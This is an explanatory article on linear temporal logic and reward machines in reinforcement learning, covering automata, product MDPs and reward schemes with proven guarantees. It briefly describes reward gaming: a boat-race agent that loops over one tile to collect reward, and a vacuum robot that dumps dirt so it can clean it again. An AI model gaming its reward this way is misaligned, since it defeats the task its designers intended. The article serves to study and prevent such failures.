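# Temporal Logic Specifications and Formally Constrained Reinforcement Learning

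## What does it mean to give a learning agent a checkable specification?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use this method when they cannot easily program the behaviour they want, such as walking in a legged robot. Instead, they have to choose rewards so that an agent maximising them also does the task.

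Researchers have developed more explicit ways of stating a task. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "always stay out of the stairwell". Any complete run of the agent either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events and gives rewards depending on its current state. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs under set limits.

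### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know them and has to find out by acting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while more general ones may use the whole history.

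A reward function r assigns a number to each state and action. Since a run may go on forever, the usual objective gives later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the value r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of this sum. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the sum.

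A plausible reward can produce the wrong behaviour. Alechina and Logan's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* describes a simulated boat race from 2017. The designer wants the boat to sail laps, so the boat gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile on the course in the direction of the arrow, and a small penalty for moving the wrong way round. The agent learns to shuttle back and forth over a single arrow tile, collecting the 3 on each re-entry and incurring the small penalty in between, without ever completing a lap. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since this behaviour does earn reward. Rewarding only finished laps would prevent the shuttling, but an agent that receives no reward until it finishes a lap may need a very large number of trials to learn the task, or may not learn it at all.

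Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to using the same rewards both to define the agent's task and to guide its learning. They also note that some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward on states and actions. Suppose a robot must drive from its dock to a shelf and back. Halfway along the aisle, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to the shelf, but a reward based only on the current state and action cannot depend on that history.

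### Propositions, traces and formulas

Suppose a robot works in a small building where a mailroom, a lab and a stairwell all open onto a corridor. The robot should keep visiting both the mailroom and the lab for as long as it runs, and it should never enter the stairwell.

To state this in LTL, we first choose the atomic propositions, the basic statements that are true or false at each step. Three are enough here: m ("the robot is in the mailroom"), l ("the robot is in the lab") and s ("the robot is in the stairwell"). A labelling function maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions true in it. The mailroom gets the label {m}, and the corridor gets the empty set ∅. A real robot's state also includes its exact position, speed and battery charge, but the labelling discards whatever the propositions do not cover. In a simulator, the labels come from the program's record of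 where things are, while a physical robot relies on a detector, which can be wrong.

As the robot moves, the labelling turns its run into a trace, an infinite sequence of such sets. Formulas of LTL are statements about traces. Any atomic proposition is a formula, and one builds larger formulas with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and the temporal operators X, F, G and U. Write w for a trace, w[0] for its first set, and w[i:] for what remains of it from step i onwards. The following definitions agree with those of Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*:

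- w satisfies a proposition a if a belongs to w[0].
- w satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ, and φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both φ and ψ.
- w satisfies X φ ("next") if w[1:] satisfies φ.
- w satisfies F φ ("eventually") if w[i:] satisfies φ for some i ≥ 0.
- w satisfies G φ ("always") if w[i:] satisfies φ for every i ≥ 0.
- w satisfies φ U ψ ("until") if w[j:] satisfies ψ for some j ≥ 0, and w[k:] satisfies φ for every k before j.

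"Eventually" includes the present moment, so a robot that starts in the lab already satisfies F l. "Until" is stricter than in everyday English, because ψ must eventually become true. In the boat race, Alechina and Logan write roughly G(up → X(¬up U right)) for one of the arrows, where → means "implies". This requires that whenever the boat is on the "up" arrow, it must stay off that arrow from the next step until it reaches the "right" one. The shuttling boat breaks this rule the first time it returns to its tile.

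The robot's task becomes

GF m ∧ GF l ∧ G ¬s.

The last part requires the robot to stay out of the stairwell at every step. In GF m, the inner formula F m is true at a given moment if the robot is in the mailroom then or at some later time. The G requires F m to be true at every moment, so there must always be another visit to come, which means the robot must visit the mailroom infinitely often.

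Two traces show how the check goes. In the first the robot patrols:

∅, {m}, ∅, {l}, ∅, {m}, ∅, {l}, … and so on forever.

No set contains s, so G ¬s holds. Counting from step 0, m is true at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on. From any step the next m is at most three steps away, so F m is true everywhere and GF m holds. GF l holds for the same reason, since l is true at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. The trace therefore satisfies the formula.

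In the second trace the robot visits the mailroom once, drives to the lab and stays there:

∅, {m}, ∅, {l}, {l}, {l}, … with {l} forever.

Again G ¬s holds, and so does GF l, since l is true at every step from step 3 on. But m is true only at step 1, so F m holds at steps 0 and 1 and fails at step 2. GF m therefore fails, and so does the whole conjunction. The robot violates the specification even though it has visited both rooms and stayed out of the stairwell.

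### Classes of formula

The stairwell clause and the patrol clauses are different kinds of property. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the standard classification, which builds properties of infinite sequences from tests on finite ones. Suppose the test is "the robot is in the lab at the latest step", applied to each finite beginning of a trace. The trace satisfies G l if every beginning passes, F l if at least one passes, GF l if infinitely many pass, and FG l if all but finitely many pass. These four conditions define the classes in the last four rows below. The first row contains the formulas that can always be decided after a fixed number of steps.

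| Class | Typical formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary (finite-horizon) | a ∧ X a | a holds for the first two steps |
| Safety | G ¬a | a never happens |
| Guarantee | F a | a happens at least once |
| Recurrence | GF a | a happens infinitely often |
| Persistence | FG a | from some point on, a holds forever |

Yang and colleagues note that familiar control problems fall into these classes. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG up. The order of F and G matters. The patrolling robot satisfies GF l but not FG l, because it keeps leaving the lab, whereas the parked robot satisfies both. Negation swaps the classes in pairs. A trace violates a "never" formula if the forbidden event eventually happens, and it violates GF m if it satisfies FG ¬m, which means that from some point on the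 robot is never in the mailroom, as in the second trace.

A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a safety and a guarantee formula, and every safety or guarantee formula is also a recurrence formula. Manna and Pnueli proved that each of their four classes is closed under conjunction. The running formula is a conjunction of two recurrence formulas and a safety formula, so it is a recurrence formula too. The scheme's other two classes are wider. Obligation contains the Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee formulas, and reactivity contains the Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas. Every LTL formula is a reactivity formula.

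Most of the 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998 are safety properties, which require that something never happens. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the temporal logic toolkit Spot, puts each pattern in the narrowest class that fits and counts 37 safety, 12 recurrence, two obligation, two reactivity, one guarantee and one persistence. The count doesn't measure how often engineers use each pattern, and the patterns come from software, where "reach the goal" is perhaps a less typical requirement than in robotics.

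The class also determines what an observer can conclude from a finite log. One step into the stairwell permanently violates G ¬s, and one visit to the lab permanently satisfies F l. No finite log can settle whether GF m holds, because a robot that has patrolled for a year may park tomorrow, and a parked robot may set off again. An observer can therefore conclude from a finite log that the robot has violated the running formula by entering the stairwell, but never that it has satisfied the formula.

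The formula can still be checked if one has a model and not just a log. The patrolling robot moves in a loop of four steps. Anyone who knows this can inspect the loop, see that it contains m and l but not s, and conclude that the infinite trace satisfies the formula. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, showed that for any system with finitely many states, one can decide in this way, from the graph of states and transitions, whether every occurrence of one condition eventually leads to another. Model checking, the automated comparison of a system's model with a formula, rests on the same idea. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities starts without such a graph.

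### From one trace to a policy

A policy in an uncertain environment can produce many different runs, only some of which satisfy the formula. The natural score for a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run satisfies the formula. The learning problem is to find a policy that maximizes this probability.

In a small example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to the goal, where the agent stays, with probability 0.5, and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step. Under the specification "eventually reach the goal", the first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, however small ε is, because the agent can wait indefinitely. A discounted reward of 1 for each step at the goal can reverse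 this order, because it lowers the value of arriving late, while the satisfaction probability doesn't depend on arrival time. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give the first action an expected value of 4.5 and the second about 0.74.

Besides ignoring delay, satisfaction probability cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones when no policy has a positive probability of satisfying the specification. Suppose that each trip to the lab carries a one per cent chance of falling into the stairwell. A patrolling robot completes its first hundred trips safely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and this probability approaches zero as the number of trips grows. A robot that stops visiting the lab violates GF l instead. Every policy therefore has satisfaction probability 0 and is optimal by this measure, so a careful patrol scores no better than driving straight down the stairs.

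Maximizing satisfaction probability can also require a policy to use memory. In the corridor, a robot that looks only at its current state and always makes the same choice there can keep returning to the mailroom or to the lab, but not both. To keep visiting both, it can remember which room it visited last. In this particular building, it could instead toss a coin each time, which takes it to both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. Randomizing does not help with every formula. The best policy for an LTL formula generally depends on the full history, so Yang and colleagues let policies use it. In practice, the memory comes from an automaton, a finite-state device that reads the trace and records progress on the formula.

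### From programs to learning agents

Pnueli devised his temporal logic for programs. In the classical theory of program correctness, a program starts, computes and stops, and is correct if its output is right. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so Pnueli asked whether certain conditions hold throughout its execution and whether every request eventually gets a response. His logic had only two operators, F ("eventually") and G ("always"). It applied to any system that moves from state to state in discrete steps, though all his examples came from programming and he mentioned programs for driving robots only in passing. A reinforcement learning agent also moves through states in this way, producing an endless sequence, and its designer cares about the whole sequence.

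Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that engineers first applied formal specifications to robot controllers that did not learn. Deep neural networks then made controllers more capable but much harder to analyse, while rewards and demonstrations offered no guarantees and could not concisely express tasks with several stages. A formula is also easy to extend. If the robot must now recharge regularly, one adds ∧ GF c for the charging station and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a new reward term would have to be balanced against all the old ones. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow specifications they did not train on, includes a similar task. Its formula, GF b ∧ GF g ∧ G ¬(y ∨ m), requires a simulated robot to keep returning to a blue and a green zone and never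 touch a yellow or a magenta one.

### Verification and validity

A robot that has been proved to satisfy its formula might still behave in ways nobody wants. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016; first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015) treats this as a question of validity ("Did I build the right system?"). It distinguishes validity from verification ("Did I build the system right?"), which is about whether the system has the formal properties its designers wanted to prove.

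They observe that a verification theorem guarantees that behaviour satisfies certain requirements only if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. A verified agent can therefore still behave badly if an assumption is false or a requirement is mistaken. A proof about the mail robot assumes a floor plan, some facts about how the robot moves, and a labelling function that recognises the stairwell. If any of these is wrong, the robot may go down the stairs even though the proof is valid. Their example of a mistaken requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

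Logic helps with verification because it lets us state precisely what a proof must establish. It cannot help in the same way with validity. Russell and colleagues argue that nobody can verify the specification itself, because that would require a separate formal definition of "desirable" behaviour to compare it with. They add that software engineers often find it harder to write correct specifications than correct code.

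The problem predates the use of specifications for learning agents. Manna and Pnueli describe two processes that share a resource, where the specification forbids them to use it at the same time but doesn't require that each eventually gets its turn. A program in which neither process ever touches the resource meets this specification. Similarly, the mail robot could satisfy G ¬s alone by standing in the corridor forever, and a boat that never reaches an arrow tile never breaks the boat-race rule above. As a partial remedy, Manna and Pnueli suggest using their classes as a checklist to see whether the specification is missing an important property of each kind. This would catch the missing "eventually" but not a missing deadline. The running formula has no deadline, so a robot whose visits to the lab grow ever further apart still satisfies it. Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement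 Learning*, still counts coarse and under-specified formulas among the main limits on the practical use of the approach.

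## How is a temporal logic formula turned into a learning problem?

An LTL formula is either true or false of a complete infinite run, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward after every step. Most methods therefore translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, and attach rewards to the combination. Existing software does the translation, and combining the two is routine. Choosing the rewards has proved harder, and several published schemes turned out to favour policies that violate the formula.

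### From formula to automaton

The running formula, GF m ∧ GF l ∧ G ¬s, needs an automaton with three states. It starts in "waiting for m". At each step it reads the set of propositions true at that moment, which determines its next state:

| Current state | reads ∅ | reads {m} | reads {l} | reads {s} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for m | waiting for m | waiting for l | waiting for m | violated |
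| Waiting for l | waiting for l | waiting for l | waiting for m (accepting) | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The accepting transition completes a round of both rooms. Under the Büchi condition, the automaton accepts a trace if it takes an accepting transition infinitely often. On the patrolling trace ∅, {m}, ∅, {l}, …, this happens at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on, so the automaton accepts. When the robot parks in the lab, it happens only once, at step 3, and the automaton then stays in "waiting for m" forever. An omega-regular objective is a condition that a finite automaton can recognise in this way, and every LTL formula expresses one.

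This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as FG m, "from some point on, stay in the mailroom". However long the robot has been in the mailroom, the trace so far does not show whether it will stay there. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula. Its initial state loops on every label, and at any moment the automaton may jump to a second state without reading a label. There, {m} triggers an accepting loop and any other label leads to a trap. Everything except the jump is deterministic, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one choice of when to jump produces an accepting run.

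During learning, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a guess about the future. The agent cannot take back a wrong guess, but it can guess differently after the reset that starts the next episode. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) note in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that unrestricted nondeterminism would not work, because the right choice may then depend on future events. Even a limit-deterministic automaton must be constructed so that, in every MDP, the highest achievable probability of acceptance equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

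### The product MDP

The product MDP combines the environment with the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The building has four locations (corridor, mailroom, lab and stairwell) and the automaton has three states, so there are 12 pairs. When the robot takes action a in the pair (s, q), the environment draws the next location s′ and the automaton reads the label of s:

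P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the automaton's next state after reading L(s) in q, and 0 otherwise.

The corridor now appears three times. In (corridor, waiting for m) the robot can head for the mailroom, and in (corridor, waiting for l) for the lab. A policy that depends only on the current pair can therefore patrol both rooms, which a deterministic policy that depends only on the location could not do. A program doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can update the automaton state as the labels come in. The product can still be large. Bozkurt and colleagues tested a robot that must check on a baby, return to its charger, fetch an adult if the baby wakes and avoid a danger zone. Their formula needs a 47-state automaton, which turns a 20-cell grid into 940 product states.

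The infinite condition becomes a matter of reaching the right part of the product. An end component is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in each, that the agent can stay inside forever while still being able to get from any of its states to any other. Under every policy, a run settles in some end component with probability 1. If the robot moves reliably, the patrol is an end component with four states:

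(corridor, waiting for m) → (mailroom, waiting for m) → (corridor, waiting for l) → (lab, waiting for l) → back to the start.

It is an accepting end component because it contains the accepting transition. Parking in (lab, waiting for m) is also an end component, but it contains no accepting transition. The maximum satisfaction probability is the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying there. When each trip to the lab carried a risk of the stairwell, the robot could not be sure of staying inside the patrol, so no accepting end component remained and every policy scored 0.

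Someone who knows the transition probabilities can find the accepting end components by searching the graph and then compute the best policy by linear programming. A learning agent does not know these probabilities. Most of the work described here is model-free, so the agent learns how good its actions are without estimating the probabilities. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each state and action. After every step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The table can lead to a good policy only if the rewards express the formula correctly.

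### Why Rabin automata cause trouble

Early work used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every omega-regular objective without jumps. A Rabin condition consists of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, which penalized transitions in B and rewarded those in G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then the rewards for one of the pairs lead to such a policy.

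Hahn and colleagues refute this with a grid of four cells. The robot starts in the top left cell. "Rest" keeps it where it is, while "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. The robot must never enter the bottom right cell and must eventually stay forever in one of two cells, the top right or the bottom left. Going once and then resting succeeds with probability 1. But the two acceptable cells belong to different Rabin pairs. An agent rewarded only for the top right cell will leave the bottom left one to try again, and may enter the forbidden cell on the way. Its best chance of success is 1/(2 − p), while that of an agent rewarded only for the bottom left cell is 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both equal two thirds, so either reward function produces a policy that fails one time in three.

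Another drawback of deterministic Rabin automata is their size, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*). Limit-deterministic automata are only exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", but they are about as large as Rabin automata for the rest of LTL. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still gives size as a reason for choosing limit-deterministic automata. A Büchi condition, unlike a Rabin condition, also has no pairs to choose between and no transitions to penalise.

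### What discounting does to the patrol

With a Büchi automaton, the obvious scheme pays 1 for each accepting transition, which for the mail robot means each completed round. Suppose the robot has two routes. The short route takes four steps per round and passes the top of the stairs, where the robot slips into the stairwell with probability 0.01 per round. The long route takes ten steps and avoids the stairs entirely. If a reward that arrives after n steps counts γⁿ, the value of the short route satisfies V = 0.99γ⁴(1 + V), because with probability 0.99 the robot completes the round, collects 1 and is back where it started. Solving this, and the same equation for the long route, gives

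V(short) = 0.99γ⁴ / (1 − 0.99γ⁴) and V(long) = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰).

With γ = 0.95, the short route has a value of about 4.2 and the long one about 1.5, so the agent learns to take the short route. It eventually slips on that route with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. The long route would satisfy the formula with probability 1.

The long route has the higher value only if γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.99γ⁴, that is, if γ exceeds 0.99^(1/6), or about 0.9983. At γ = 0.999 the values are about 71 and 99, and the agent chooses correctly. But the threshold depends on the slip probability. It is about 0.983 if the robot slips in one round out of ten, and 0.9998 if it slips in one out of a thousand. The agent is not given this probability at the start, and for any γ the designer picks, a small enough slip probability makes the agent choose the wrong route. More generally, no translation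 from LTL into discounted rewards yields the right optimal policies in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) builds on this known result.

Raising γ does not always help. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with a gamble that, with probability 0.5, takes one at every step and otherwise never takes any. The steady policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.5. Under the obvious scheme, the gamble still has the higher value at every discount factor. At γ = 0.95 its value is 9.5, against 1.5 for the steady policy, and when γ is close to 1 its value is about five times as high. This happens because the scheme rewards the agent for accepting more often, whereas the Büchi condition requires only that it accept infinitely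 often.

### Three reward schemes

Hasanbeig and colleagues take their rewards from the accepting sets of a limit-deterministic automaton. An automaton for a formula like GF m ∧ GF l can have several such sets, here one for each room, and a run must visit each of them infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) describes the mechanism. The program keeps a list of the sets the agent has yet to visit. When the agent visits one, the program gives a reward and crosses that set off. When the list is empty, the program refills it. The mail robot would get a reward for each room and not just for a complete round, and this earlier feedback makes learning easier.

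The list, however, is not part of the product state. Oura and colleagues tested the scheme in a building with eight rooms around a corridor, where the robot must keep entering two of the rooms and avoid four others. As long as the robot avoids those four, the automaton for this formula stays in a single state, so the product state in the corridor is always the same and a deterministic policy keeps choosing the same room. They fixed this by adding one bit to the automaton for each accepting set, to record whether the agent has visited that set in the current round. They proved that, for γ above some threshold, maximising discounted reward finds a policy that satisfies the formula with positive probability if one exists on the repaired product. This guarantee is weak, since the gamble above also satisfies the formula with positive probability, and they left maximising that probability to future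 work.

Hasanbeig and colleagues state that, for finite MDPs, maximising the expected reward in their method is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that a 2019 version of the approach, which used a single constant discount factor, was flawed, and that a 2023 version used two discount factors. Hasanbeig and colleagues also aim for a "best available" policy when no policy can satisfy the formula. For example, if every trip risked the stairwell, an agent rewarded for each room it visits would still prefer a careful patrol to driving down the stairs.

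Hahn and colleagues let the agent collect reward only once. They add a sink to the product, a state that the agent never leaves, and fix a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The objective is to maximize the probability of reaching the sink. A run that accepts infinitely often reaches it with probability 1, however rarely it accepts, so the steady policy scores 1 and the gamble 0.5. On the short route past the stairs, the robot reaches the sink before it slips with probability 0.99(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ), which is 0.91 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.50 for ζ = 0.99. The long route scores 1 in both cases. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, as one does here, every ζ gives the right optimum.

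Otherwise ζ has to be large enough. Suppose the only way to the long route is a ramp where the robot gets permanently stuck one time in five. The long route then scores 0.8, which is below the short route's score at ζ = 0.9 but above it once ζ exceeds about 0.96. In general, Hahn and colleagues prove that the optimum is correct if (1 − ζ)f < d. Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy takes before settling in its final end component, and d is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. Both depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

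A correct optimum can also be hard to find. In one of their test models, the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends where no more are possible, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. The second chain is strictly better for every ζ. But with training fixed at 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning gave both chains equal value estimates when ζ was low, and its estimate for the first chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

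Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar effect from two discount factors. In an accepting state the agent receives 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. Everywhere else it receives nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. If γ were exactly 1, a run with infinitely many accepting states would earn

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

regardless of how far apart they are. The expected return would then equal the probability of reaching the sink in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues with ζ = γ_B. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy tends to its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. This condition makes the waiting time between accepting states count for less and less. It follows that for every γ above some threshold the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability.

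The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these settings, the long route has a value of 0.99 from the accepting state and the short route has a value of 0.50. The agent would choose correctly, but 0.50 is a poor estimate of the short route's satisfaction probability, which is 0. Lowering the estimate to 0.01 requires raising γ_B to about 0.9999 and also moving γ closer to 1.

Several later papers set γ to 1. Xuan and colleagues show the problem with this in a three-state example. From the initial state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a dead end, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of what comes next. For the dead end with γ = 1, the equation becomes V = V, so any number is a solution. If the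 learner settles on 2, the dead end looks better than the accepting state, whose value is 1. Bozkurt and colleagues had warned of the same problem, noting that Q-learning without discounting cannot lower any estimate if all of them start at 1. Setting the value to 0 wherever the agent is trapped among non-accepting states makes the solution unique, but this requires knowing where the traps are.

Each scheme therefore has a setting that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Shao (2025) gives this as one reason existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*.

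### Average rewards and the petrol station

The average reward per step over an infinite run needs no discount factor. Maximizing it leads to the right choice between the two routes, since the short route averages 0 and the long one 0.1. It still leads to wrongly choosing the gamble, which averages 0.5 against 0.1 for the alternative. Le and colleagues asked whether other rewards could ensure that every policy with the best average also has the best satisfaction probability. They allowed the rewards to depend on the environment's states and actions and on the automaton, but not on the transition probabilities.

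They first prove that this is impossible if the reward depends only on the current transition. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At its starting point, action a leaves the car where it is and action b takes it to the station, from which b brings it back. A policy that satisfies the objective visits the station once, returns and then repeats a forever. Its long-run average reward is the reward for repeating a, because a single trip does not affect an infinite average. A policy that never visits the station also repeats a forever and gets the same average. No choice of rewards can therefore make the successful policy optimal without making the failing one optimal too, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

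Making the reward depend on the car's past visits solves this problem. A reward machine can track whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once, and give a reward of 1 at each step while it has visited exactly once. The car's long-run average reward is then 1 if it visits exactly once and 0 otherwise.

To do this for any omega-regular objective, Le and colleagues start with the case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They pick smaller accepting end components with exactly one prescribed action in each state. An agent that follows these actions visits every state of the component again and again, including the accepting ones. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a component and follows the prescribed actions. After any deviation, it gives no reward for the rest of the run. Rewarding every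 step in any accepting end component would not work, because the component can contain smaller loops that never accept. For example, if a robot must visit a certain room infinitely often and can also wait next door forever, both places belong to the same accepting end component, and waiting would earn full reward.

Every run now averages either 1 or 0, so a policy's expected average is the probability that it settles into accepting behavior. The frequency of accepting transitions no longer matters, and the gamble scores 0.5, compared with 1 for the alternative. The short route past the stairs earns nothing because the possible slip keeps it out of every accepting end component.

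If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records each product transition as it occurs and computes the components from those recorded so far. Until the agent first slips, a route past the stairs looks safe and earns 1 per step. On an infinite run, however, the agent almost surely discovers every possible outcome of the actions it keeps using, so the mistaken rewards stop and do not affect the average. Discovering a new transition also cancels an earlier penalty for deviating from the prescribed actions, because those actions may have changed. Le and colleagues prove that this translation preserves optimal policies in every finite MDP, and that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

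The machine reads the environment's states and actions as well as the labels, so the theorem is consistent with an earlier result by Alur and colleagues that no machine reading only labels can do the job. The main drawback is the memory the machine may need. The mail robot has 12 product states, and with four actions and four possible next locations there are 192 conceivable transitions. The machine may have to distinguish up to 2¹⁹² sets of them, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

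Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the best average reward. In round k it uses an existing method to solve a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. For the two routes with a reward of 1 per round trip, round 598 would be the first with a discount factor above the threshold. The agent cannot tell when it has passed that point, and Le and colleagues cannot bound the time needed, since LTL objectives allow no PAC guarantee (a promise of near-optimal behaviour after a bounded number of samples). They do prove that an agent can learn LTL objectives in the limit, which had been an open problem.

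### Learning without resets

Nearly all these methods train in episodes and return the robot to its starting point after each one, but a robot that learns while it works may have only one long run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this case under two restrictions. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The objective must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a trace that satisfies it still does so after any finite beginning is added. GF m ∧ GF l qualifies, but the full mail-robot formula does not, because a beginning that includes the stairwell would violate it. One could replace G ¬s with FG ¬s, but that would allow the robot to enter the stairwell any finite number of times.

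Under these restrictions the maximum satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1, since an agent that has had bad luck can go back and try again. This makes it safe to give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. The product may still contain dead ends, even if the environment has none. For example, an automaton for "eventually always a, or eventually always not a" cannot switch between the two options once it enters the branch for one of them. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton, but not the robot, with a penalty c. An agent may gain from resetting repeatedly if the penalty is too small, but they prove that a large enough penalty prevents this. The size needed depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often, which is another quantity the agent does not know.

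With a suitable c, Differential Q-learning converges to a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability. It works like ordinary Q-learning, except that it subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward and does not discount. The theorem covers policies that depend only on the current product state. With unlimited memory, an agent that should eventually stay in a place labelled a could instead keep resetting, staying one step longer each time. Its resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of an agent that stays permanently, but it violates the objective because it never stops resetting.

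The method does not cover products in which the agent can make an irreversible move, such as entering a "violated" state. An MDP is multichain if a policy can end up in different regions with no way back. Le and colleagues knew of no average-reward algorithm with a convergence proof for the general multichain case before their own, which works through discounted problems. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, have since given algorithms that avoid discounting. These divide the state space into regions within which the agent can move freely, and learn the best average reward inside each while learning whether to stay or leave for a better region. The base algorithm converges with probability 1 and produces optimal policies after a finite time. It needs the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities, and it usually needs data from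 several runs, because a single run may never reach some regions. The small reward machine of Le and colleagues requires the same graph. A designer who knows where the robot can slip, but not how often, could therefore combine the two and learn a policy for the mail robot's full formula without choosing a discount factor.

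## What is a reward machine, and what does it add?

Le and colleagues solved the petrol-station problem with a machine that remembered whether the car had already visited the station. Reward machines come from work that started with the reward function rather than with logic. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) pointed out that somebody has to program every reward function, but in standard reinforcement learning the agent can't see that program and receives only a number after each step. It has to discover by trial and error that, for example, it must fetch something before it can deliver it. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed writing the reward as a finite-state machine and letting the learning algorithm read it.

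### Definition

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a cleaner version of the definition. A reward machine over a set of atomic propositions consists of:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀;
- a finite set F of terminal states, which is empty for tasks that never end;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions true at this step and returns the next machine state;
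- a reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each machine state an ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′).

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns just a number, which depends on the machine state and the propositions.

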